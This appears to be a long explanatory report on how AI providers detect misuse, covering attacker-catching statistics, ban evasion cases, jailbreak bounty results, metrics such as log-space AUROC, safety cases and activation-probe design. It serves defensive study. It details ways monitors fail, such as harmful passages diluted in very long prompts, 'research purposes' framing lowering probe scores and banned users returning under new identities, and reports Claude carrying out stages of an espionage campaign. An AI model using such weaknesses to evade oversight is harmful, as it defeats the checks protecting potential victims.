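chance of catching the attacker within *n* questions = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

In Redwood's example, people review the most suspicious 0.1% of questions, which catches only 5% of an attacker's questions. But an attacker who asks 100 questions still has a 99.4% chance of being caught at least once. A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 harmful questions could therefore work very well for detecting attackers who ask many questions, even though it would be hopeless for blocking individual ones.

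| Questions the attacker needs | Caught if *q* = 1% | Caught if *q* = 5% | Caught if *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |

The table shows that the number of questions matters a lot. Redwood acknowledges that a few very good answers, perhaps 1 to 30, might be enough to do serious damage. It doubts this but says the disagreement could be decisive.

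The formula also holds only if the monitor's misses are independent, which is doubtful when attackers reuse whatever worked last time. Suppose half of all attackers have a trick that always gets past the monitor, and the monitor catches 10% of the questions from the other half. The average is still 5% per question, but over 100 questions the provider catches only about half the attackers. Redwood suggests using several different monitors, so that one trick is unlikely to get past them all, and banning people who attempt jailbreaks before they find a reliable one.

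Even a 99.4% chance of catching each attacker may be too low if there are many of them. With 200 independent attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. Redwood suggests that a company should shut down its service or substantially improve its monitoring if the FBI has more than three open investigations into people who tried to build bioweapons with the company's models.

A large number of questions does not guarantee that a provider will catch misuse early if it is not monitoring that model closely. In one of its 2026 cases, Anthropic found a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only older, weaker models with less strict biology safeguards. Anthropic thinks the help was mostly clerical.

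### When banned users come back

Redwood's argument depends on bans being hard to get around. Its plan for biology therefore includes identity checks, such as asking for a passport, and the threat of prosecution. Without them, a banned attacker can open another account and continue with all the answers collected so far. In Redwood's example, a monitor that catches 5% of questions has a 99.4% chance of catching an attacker at least once over 100 questions. If nothing stops the attacker from returning, the same monitor would cause about five bans, and the attacker could ask all 100 questions by opening about five new accounts.

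In a case from May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to make it spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which can cause severe pain and fever for months. Such research could help develop vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

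The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but investigators looked further because of the combination of the subject and the institute. They found that the request was connected to a platform that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in regions where Anthropic offers no service. The classifier could not have identified this network of users from the text of the application.

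Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from new accounts under new identities. Some of the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups.

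Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm, but the case still shows that detecting people and keeping them out are separate problems. It only partly tests Redwood's plan, because the operator did not have to pass the strict identity checks that the plan calls for. But the threat of prosecution seems unlikely to deter scientists working on a state-sponsored grant, so the plan would have to rely mainly on identity checks. Anthropic concluded that providing advanced biology help safely requires evidence about the user's account and institution.

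Investigators can sometimes recognise returning users by how they work. One person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake political news, with a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic has built detection around such habits, which stay the same when a user signs up with a new email address. A determined user could change them, but that takes more effort than opening another account.

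Stolen access makes the problem even harder. Anthropic banned several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. During one break-in, they stole a victim's Claude API key and used it to run attacks on other organisations for about three weeks. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from its legitimate owner, so checking the owner's identity does not help, and blocking the key also cuts off the victim's access.

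The ShinyHunters attacks were also fast. In one, the intruders went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they used a single stolen token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic does not say what first led it to these accounts. A review the next day would have been too late for those companies, but it could have protected later targets.

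Redwood treats cybercrime differently from bioweapons for a related reason. Criminals already hack for a living, so the main danger is that a model makes their labour cheaper. Redwood estimates that holding criminal use below 100,000 questions might be enough to keep total damage below $100 million. A provider could then tolerate many individual failures, but it would have to estimate total criminal use, including the part its monitors miss.

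### What 832 banned accounts can tell us

Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as its most notable and novel, and says they are not typical misuse. The company chose them from seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and the unauthorised copying of its models' abilities. The cases prove that these kinds of misuse happen, but they can't be used to work out how common misuse is, because the report doesn't include a count of all the accounts Anthropic checked and leaves out operations that nobody detected. The same problem applies to similar reports from other companies, such as the threat tracker on model copying that Google published earlier in 2026.

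One part of the report comes closer to a count. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Even this search could cover only activity that Anthropic had connected to those institutions.

Anthropic's largest published set of cases concerns cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact.

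About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it for *lateral movement*, or spreading from one compromised computer to others in the same network. The accounts in this smaller group averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole set. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which gives such activities a high weight.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a move towards more dangerous uses, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The 832 accounts are a subset of those that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify their techniques. Users who did little with Claude, or whom Anthropic stopped early, are probably underrepresented.

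The analysis is more informative about which warning signs work. The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group that broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November 2025. The account used 30 of the catalogued techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. An alarm based on the number of techniques would have ranked this campaign alongside much less serious ones.

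GTG-1002 stood out because it connected Claude Code to hacking tools and let Claude carry out many stages of the attack, including deciding what to do next and which data to collect. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for this kind of autonomous coordination. Anthropic is developing detection signals for it, and has extended its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques most common among the riskiest accounts.

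## How is a misuse monitor tested, and how far can the results be trusted?

Before relying on a monitor, a company needs to know how many attacks it will miss and how many harmless requests it will flag. No single test measures both well. Developers can count how many known attacks the monitor catches, but the next attacker may try something new. Running it on real traffic doesn't show how many attacks it misses. Anthropic and Google therefore combine several tests, including labelled examples kept out of training, collections of ordinary chats, shadow deployment on live traffic, and attacks by people paid to try to get past the monitor.

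### Held-out examples

The simplest test uses labelled examples that the monitor did not see in training. If one attacker sends fifty variations on a trick and the developer splits them evenly between the training and test data, the monitor only has to recognise a trick it was trained on. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by drawing their test set of about 7,000 exchanges only from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training.

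Kramár and colleagues made all nine of their test sets differ from the training data in some way. Their harmless traffic came from one Google product for training and another for testing. They also tested on harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, although they had trained nearly all of their monitors only on short prompts.

Disguising an attack can also make it harmless, and then letting it through is not a mistake. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise known cyberattack requests. They counted a disguise as a success only if it got past the monitor and the monitored model's answer was at least as harmful as the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

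Their attacking program was a poor substitute for a persistent person. In early experiments, they gave it ten turns and told it after each one whether it had succeeded, but it did worse than it would have with ten independent first attempts. A monitor that withstands such a program may still fail against a person who learns from failed attempts.

### Ordinary chats and live traffic

One monitor can look better than another just because it is set to flag more. To compare monitors fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, almost all of them harmless.

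Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of chats. If a monitor flags 10 chats in a sample of 10,000, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. A rate measured on WildChat also may not hold for Anthropic's customers, who are different users. Anthropic set its older pair of input and output classifiers and its exchange classifier to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, but on production traffic the pair refused almost twice as large a share of queries as the exchange classifier did.

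Shadow deployment runs a monitor on the company's own traffic without letting it block anything. Anthropic tested its newest system this way throughout December 2025, recording what the system would have refused. This kind of test gives a realistic flag rate and computing cost. It shows very little about how much misuse the monitor misses, and nothing about how attackers will adapt, because they have no blocks to adapt to.

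### Why the usual summary score misleads

Each threshold gives a monitor one false positive rate and one catch rate, which is the share of harmful cases the monitor flags. Plotting the catch rate against the false positive rate for every threshold produces the *ROC curve*. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, or *AUROC*. The AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

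AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 1. Nine tenths of that range lies above 0.1, where the monitor would flag more than one harmless request in ten. Rates below 0.001, which matter most for a monitor that blocks requests, make up a thousandth of the range. A monitor can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still be useless at any threshold a company would choose.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, used *log-space AUROC* instead. They considered only false positive rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and spaced them logarithmically, so that the stretch from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as the stretch from 0.01 to 0.1. If *C*(*f*) is the catch rate at false positive rate *f*, and we scale the area so that a perfect monitor scores 1, then

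log-space AUROC = ½ ∫ *C*(10ᵘ) d*u*, with *u* running from −3 to −1

Two invented monitors show the difference.

| | Catch rate at false positive rates below 1% | Catch rate at false positive rates above 1% | AUROC | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 20% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Monitor B | 80% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.88 |

AUROC puts A ahead, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, B catches four times as many attacks.

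The researchers found that the catch rate at the one false positive rate that matters was too noisy a measure. With 5,000 harmless test examples, for instance, the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.001 depends on the five or so that score highest.

Log-space AUROC still gives half its weight to false positive rates between 1% and 10%, which are acceptable for the first stage of a cascade but far too high for blocking users. The score also depends on which harmless examples are in the test. This study included many from OR-bench, a test set with a high proportion of harmless prompts that look suspicious, so its false positive rates should be well above those in everyday use. No summary metric can make up for easy attacks, and the study's red-teaming prompts came from people who were attacking other models and knew nothing about the monitors under test.

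### How many missed attacks is a false alarm worth?

Google DeepMind's researchers also wanted a single number for choosing thresholds and ranking monitors, but they made the trade-off explicit. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false flags on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false flags on "hard negatives", which are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. The published scores match this formula:

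error = (50 × *F* + 2 × *H* + 5 × *M*) / 57

Here *F* is the average false positive rate on two sets of ordinary traffic, *H* is the average on two sets of hard negatives, and *M* is the average miss rate on five sets of attacks. The results must be averaged within each group first, because a plain weighted mean of all nine would give Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a text classifier, an error of 3.1% instead of the published 2.04%.

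Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error of any single monitor in the main comparison, at about 2%, though this does not mean it was wrong 2% of the time. It flagged about 0.5% of ordinary traffic and 16.9% of the hard negatives, and missed 11.5% of the attacks.

The weights reflect a value judgement that a rise of one percentage point in false flags on ordinary traffic is as bad as a rise of ten points in the miss rate. The researchers chose them because real attacks are very rare and because they almost never want to flag an ordinary request, though they accept an occasional flag on a hard negative.

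When attacks are rare, the weights count a missed attack as much worse than a false flag, because they apply to rates and not to individual cases. If one exchange in a million is harmful, then in every 10 million exchanges a ten-point rise in the miss rate lets through one more attack, while a one-point rise in the false-flag rate flags about 100,000 more harmless exchanges. The weights treat these two rises as equally bad, so one missed attack counts as much as 100,000 false flags. If one exchange in a thousand is harmful, a missed attack counts as much as only about 100 false flags. Anyone borrowing the formula would need to decide whether that ratio suits the harm in question.

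The ranking depends heavily on how much weight misses are given. Kramár and colleagues originally gave them a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates. They published both sets of results. With the original weight, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks eighth instead of first, and a probe that missed 92% of attacks hidden in very long prompts ranks third.

Small test sets make the ranking even less certain. The published percentages suggest that the set of long harmless prompts had only about 800 examples. Given the weight of 50, four more false flags from Gemini 2.5 Flash on those prompts would have put it behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's error bars do not help much in comparing probes with language models, because they reflect variation between training runs for probes but the limited size of the test set for language models.

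### Paying people to break it

Only human red-teaming tests whether someone who keeps trying can get past the monitor. In tests that Cunningham and colleagues reported in January 2026, Anthropic gave participants access to a guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight. Anthropic paid them according to how many questions the method got the model to answer, with a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign.

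Language models graded the answers. For each question, they first listed key information based on what a model without safeguards would say. An answer counted as harmful if it contained at least half as much of this information as that model's answer. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a *high-risk vulnerability*.

Participants put different amounts of effort into attacking each system, so the researchers divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries. The table below includes 95% Poisson intervals, which are standard for counts of rare, independent events but are not from the paper.

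| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Text-only cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four. It has the lowest discovery rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery, and a second would have doubled it.

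Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare them directly. If the production system and the original pair of classifiers were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems would be in the production system, given the number of queries each received. That is weak evidence of an improvement. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as easy to break as the original pair, the chance of a gap at least this large in their favour would be about 4.5%. The newer designs are therefore probably harder to break as a group, but we can't tell from these data which of them is best.

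Even these calculations are generous, because they treat every query as an independent attempt. One skilled person may send thousands of related queries and then find several vulnerabilities in a week. The query count also includes only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This cutoff was meant to exclude people who were using their free access for something else, but it makes the count depend partly on how strict each system was.

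The tests also involved different models. The original pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the text-only cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that changing the model between the first two tests mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward, and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The extra help probably made participants more effective, which would mean the newer systems faced a harder test than the results reflect. But the new questions could have been harder or easier to unlock, and nobody tested the old system under the new rules.

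The most prominent claim about the production system is that no participant found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Participants had found four such jailbreaks against the original pair. At the same rate per query, we would expect 1.1 in the production system's 198,000 queries, with about a one in three chance of finding none.

A bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. The programme also found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the text-only cascade, but according to a footnote, experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

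Discovery times have similar problems. The one vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, which the paper presents as the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But a system with 13 discoveries will usually have a shorter minimum time than an equally strong system with only one. The times are also self-reported by the successful participants and leave out the hours spent by everyone who failed.

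### How serious is a given jailbreak?

A count of vulnerabilities above the threshold doesn't show how serious each one is. One may give novices slightly better learning material, while another gives criminals a new means of attack. In a post on Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic proposed a draft *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* scale to give developers and governments a common way to describe the difference. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

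The score combines four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method.

Adding the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

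Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so attackers gain nothing from the model's help.

Measuring severity against existing tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond. But a jailbreak's severity can fall because a competitor has released a capable model with weak safeguards, even though the monitor has not improved, so the scale cannot replace a miss rate. Someone must also judge what attackers could already do, and a developer rating flaws in its own product has a stake in that judgment.

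### From test results to a decision

A company can't determine from any of these numbers whether a model is safe to release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, proposes a process for deciding in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It asks developers to start by stating what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. Developers then list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, and plan regular retests, since new jailbreaks can make old results obsolete. Finally, they decide whether all this is enough to justify the claim they started with. The institute wants outsiders to gather or check some of the evidence, and recommends showing them the final argument too.

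This kind of argument is called a *safety case*. Shah and colleagues take their definition from a British defence standard, which requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it is not capable of giving dangerous help. Once a model is capable of it, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

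Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such an argument for a hypothetical developer. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. They ask how much the safeguards slow these people down, and whether the delay is enough to make most of them give up or fail.

A red team first tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many hours each member spends per successful answer. The developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty, because banning their accounts would interrupt the test. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

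The developer then puts these times into a model of risk:

annual risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates the risk for a world without the AI model and for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

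Safeguards reduce risk by making misuse take longer. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attacker needs 100 answers and could get five a day from an unguarded model, which would take 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 80, the safeguards reduce the number who get that far by 90%. A monitor can therefore contribute a lot to safety even if it is possible to beat.

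The safety case also covers what happens if someone publishes a universal jailbreak after release. The developer keeps the red team working and promises to fix the problem or restrict access within a month. This is fast enough in the paper's simulation, where risk takes three months to rise above the limit after the safeguards collapse. Both figures are illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary, and the three months depend on numbers they chose for the simulation.

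Unlike a vulnerability rate alone, this approach connects test results to a decision. But much of its evidence is expert judgement, including judgements about whether the test requests are representative and how many people would attempt an attack. Clymer and colleagues describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say it works poorly for harms that need only a few answers or happen quickly. It would be hard to apply to the ShinyHunters intrusions, in which experienced criminals stole data within hours.

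### Who has checked the results independently?

Most of the detailed numbers so far come from the companies that built the monitors. Outsiders have tested some of these systems, but they usually test the model and its safeguards together and publish less detail.

The most direct public comparison comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group tested each of four models with 1,500 attacks that combined publicly documented jailbreak techniques. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

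| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The gap between these models is far too large to be due to chance. But if the attacks were a random sample, no successes in 1,500 attempts would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 500. FAR.AI also used known techniques and describes its standard as a minimum, so the result does not show how well Claude or GPT would withstand an expert who designs an attack specifically for one of them.

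Government testers have spent more effort on attacks of that kind. The AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the rise at from minutes to several hours, and says testers could get around the safeguards of every system they examined. In red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse, the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. In February 2026 it announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

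Robustness to jailbreaks varies a lot between kinds of harm, according to the speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI. One model took testers about five hours to jailbreak, but that figure applies only to a narrow category of biological requests. If a company publishes only a single figure for bioweapons, we therefore learn little about how well it monitors for fraud.

Artificial Analysis's *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, which makes it harder for a model to score well by refusing everything. But the index still measures how a model responds to test prompts, not whether the provider would notice a suspicious account.

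Several important results remain private. In its January 2026 paper, Anthropic thanks the AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for testing versions of its system, but does not say what each of them found. OpenAI has published catch rates for its two-tier monitor without the matching false positive rates. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by GovAI, recommends that companies publish both rates, using shared tests, and report separately on each version of a product, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It also notes that current evaluations mostly test the model itself and leave out many other safeguards, including access controls and monitoring after release. The account reviews and investigations that are supposed to catch what the classifiers miss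 have no public measurement comparable to the red-teaming counts.

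## How does a probe detect misuse from a model's internal activity?

A text classifier has to process the whole conversation from scratch, even though the guarded model has just processed the same text to write its reply. A probe instead reuses the activations that the guarded model has already computed. The probe is tiny, often a single weighted sum. The harder part is combining the thousands of scores it produces for one conversation.

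### From activations to a score

Take one token and the list of numbers that the guarded model has computed for it at one layer. Call the list *x*, with entries *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on up to *x*_d. The probe has a matching list of weights, *w*, and one extra number, *b*. Its score for the token is

*z* = *w*·*x* + *b* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*

A positive weight means that a larger activation raises the score, and *b* shifts every score up or down by the same amount. The sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability:

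*p* = σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of −4 gives about 2%, and a score of +6 gives 99.8%.

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If *x* = (2, −1, 0.5), *w* = (1.5, −0.5, 2) and *b* = −3, the score is 3 + 0.5 + 1 − 3 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 82%.

This is a *linear* probe. Each activation adds to the score separately, so the probe can't respond to a combination of two activations unless the guarded model already represents that combination. Kramár and colleagues therefore pass the activations through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units before calculating most of their scores.

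Developers must also choose which layers to use. Kramár and colleagues take activations from halfway through Gemini. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, picked layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B after testing the layers on their training data. Cunningham and colleagues, in Anthropic's January 2026 system, join the lists from every layer into one because probes on fewer layers missed more attacks.

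### Training the weights

The weights come from labelled examples. For each example, the training program compares *p* with the label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), using the same penalty as for text classifiers:

loss = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

To reduce this loss for a linear probe, the program subtracts η(*p* − *y*)*x* from the probe's weights and η(*p* − *y*) from *b*, where η is a small step size. The guarded model stays unchanged. If the token in the example above came from a harmless text, then *p* − *y* is 0.82. With η at 0.1, one step lowers the score from 1.5 to about 0.99 and the probability from 82% to 73%. After many such steps over many examples, the weights pick out whatever differs most reliably between the harmful and harmless activations.

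A probe has few weights, so it can learn from fairly little data. Kramár and colleagues used only 3,175 prompts. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. Cunningham and colleagues found that training their 2026 probe on more than about a quarter of their examples did not improve it. They labelled the examples with probabilities from a text classifier, so the probe partly learned to reproduce that classifier's outputs. Ordinary yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

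A probe can also learn shortcuts in training, such as relying on particular words. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, which could lead to significant harm but don't necessarily involve misuse. They used GPT-4o to write training examples, but in the first batch, telltale words too often revealed which conversations were high-stakes. They changed the procedure and used a simple word-counting classifier to remove examples that such words gave away. Their probe still flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency".

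Storing the activations for training can be impractical. At two bytes per number, activations from all layers of the model in Anthropic's cost estimate would take up about 377 kilobytes per token, or 7.5 gigabytes for an exchange of 20,000 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving the data took far longer than recomputing it, so they ran the guarded model again during training and tested several probes on the activations at once. Kramár and colleagues used activations from only one layer and recommend saving them to disk.

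### Why a probe costs so little to run

To use a probe on all layers, the system multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, which takes two operations per activation. The Anthropic estimate assumes 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many as the probe needs.

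Cunningham and colleagues meant the 377,000 figure for Google's Gemma 3 27B, but McKenzie and colleagues list that model as having 62 layers with 5,376 numbers each. With those dimensions, the probe would need about 667,000 operations per token, and the text classifier would still need about 12,000 times as many.

A company would not get this saving if it ran a second large model just to put a probe on it, because it would also have to pay for that model's computation.

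Probes also save time. A separate classifier can't process a new token until the guarded model has produced it, and must then run its own full pass. A probe's score is ready almost as soon as the activations are, while the guarded model is still generating its response.

### Turning token scores into one verdict

A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 scores, but the system needs one decision. The simplest method is to take the mean. If *z*ⱼ is the score of token *j* and there are *n* tokens, then

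mean score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *z*ⱼ

For a linear probe, the average of the scores for each token equals the score of the average activation, so developers can train on one averaged list of numbers per conversation instead of one list per token.

Averaging the token scores fails when the harmful part of a prompt is short. Suppose 990 tokens score −4 and 10 consecutive tokens score +6. The mean is (990 × −4 + 10 × 6) / 1,000 = −3.9, so with a threshold of 0 the monitor does not flag the prompt.

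The opposite approach is to take the highest score of any token, which is +6 here. But then a single stray word can trigger a flag. The *maximum of rolling means* is a compromise. It averages the scores in every run of *k* consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

rolling score = maxₜ (1/*k*) (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₖ₊₁)

With *k* = 10, the harmful passage exactly fills one window, so the score is +6 and the monitor flags the prompt. If only one token scored +6 and the rest scored −4, the highest window average would be −3, so the monitor would not flag the prompt.

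An *exponential moving average* also smooths the scores but gives the most weight to recent tokens. It updates a running value *e*ₜ at each token:

*e*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*e*ₜ₋₁

The final score is the highest value that *e*ₜ reaches. Anthropic's 2025 study of monitors that need little compute, also by Cunningham and colleagues, used α = 0.5, which gives half the weight to the latest token, a quarter to the one before, and so on. Recent tokens count for so much that the method is still sensitive to single words. In the example with one stray token, *e*ₜ jumps from −4 to +1, enough for a flag. The 2025 study averaged probabilities instead of raw scores, but the example would still be flagged, with a value of about 0.51.

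McKenzie and colleagues also tried a *softmax* average, which gives higher-scoring tokens more weight:

softmax score = Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/φ) *z*ⱼ / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/φ)

The number φ controls how much the high scores dominate. A very large φ gives nearly the mean, and a φ close to 0 gives nearly the maximum.

| Method | 10 consecutive tokens at +6, the rest at −4 | One stray token at +6, the rest at −4 |
|---|---|---|
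| Mean | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| Highest token | +6 | +6 |
| Softmax average, φ = 5 | −3.3 | −3.9 |
| Exponential moving average, α = 0.5 | +6.0 | +1 |
| Maximum of rolling means, *k* = 10 | +6 | −3 |

With a threshold of 0, only the rolling method gives the right answer in both columns. The example favours this method, though, because the harmful passage is exactly as long as the window. If the passage were only four tokens long, the highest window average would be 0.

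### Letting the probe learn which tokens matter

All of these methods use a fixed rule to combine the scores. An *attention probe* instead learns how much weight to give each token. It has two lists of weights, *q* and *v*. If *y*ⱼ is the list of numbers for token *j*, then *q*·*y*ⱼ determines how much the token counts and *v*·*y*ⱼ is its score:

attention score = Σⱼ e^(*q*·*y*ⱼ) (*v*·*y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ e^(*q*·*y*ⱼ)

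Kramár and colleagues use several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results.

McKenzie and colleagues show how scores and weights interact. In a prompt about laundering money, "money" and "launder" got high scores and a lot of weight, so the probe classified the prompt as high-stakes. In another prompt, "jammer" got a high score, but "research" and "purposes" got most of the weight, so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes. A claim to be doing research can therefore lead the probe to classify a prompt as low-stakes even when the prompt names a dangerous object.

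An attention probe may seem to need all the earlier tokens again whenever a new one arrives. Kramár and colleagues show that it needs only two stored numbers per head, the current weighted average *A* and the total weight so far. If the new token has score *s* and accounts for a share β of the updated total weight, then

new *A* = old *A* + β(*s* − old *A*)

The work per token therefore stays the same however long the conversation gets.

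Attention can still miss a short harmful passage in a very long text. Suppose each harmful token gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight as an ordinary one. In the example with 10 harmful tokens and 990 others, the harmful passage gets 60% of the weight and the final score is about +2. With a million ordinary tokens instead, the passage gets only 0.15% of the weight and the score falls to −3.99.

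*MultiMax*, a design from Kramár and colleagues, prevents this dilution by taking the highest score for each head and ignoring all the other tokens:

MultiMax score = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ·*y*ⱼ)

Here *h* runs over the heads. Even a million harmless tokens can't lower this score. The researchers also combined attention with rolling windows in a probe that calculates an attention-weighted average inside each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result, so a harmful passage shares the weight only with nearby tokens.

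### What goes wrong over a million tokens

Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, because every additional token is another chance for a stray high score. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a score above the threshold, then

chance of a false flag = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false positive, the false positive rate would be 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 63% for a prompt of a million. Real scores are not independent, but the false positive rate will still tend to rise with prompt length.

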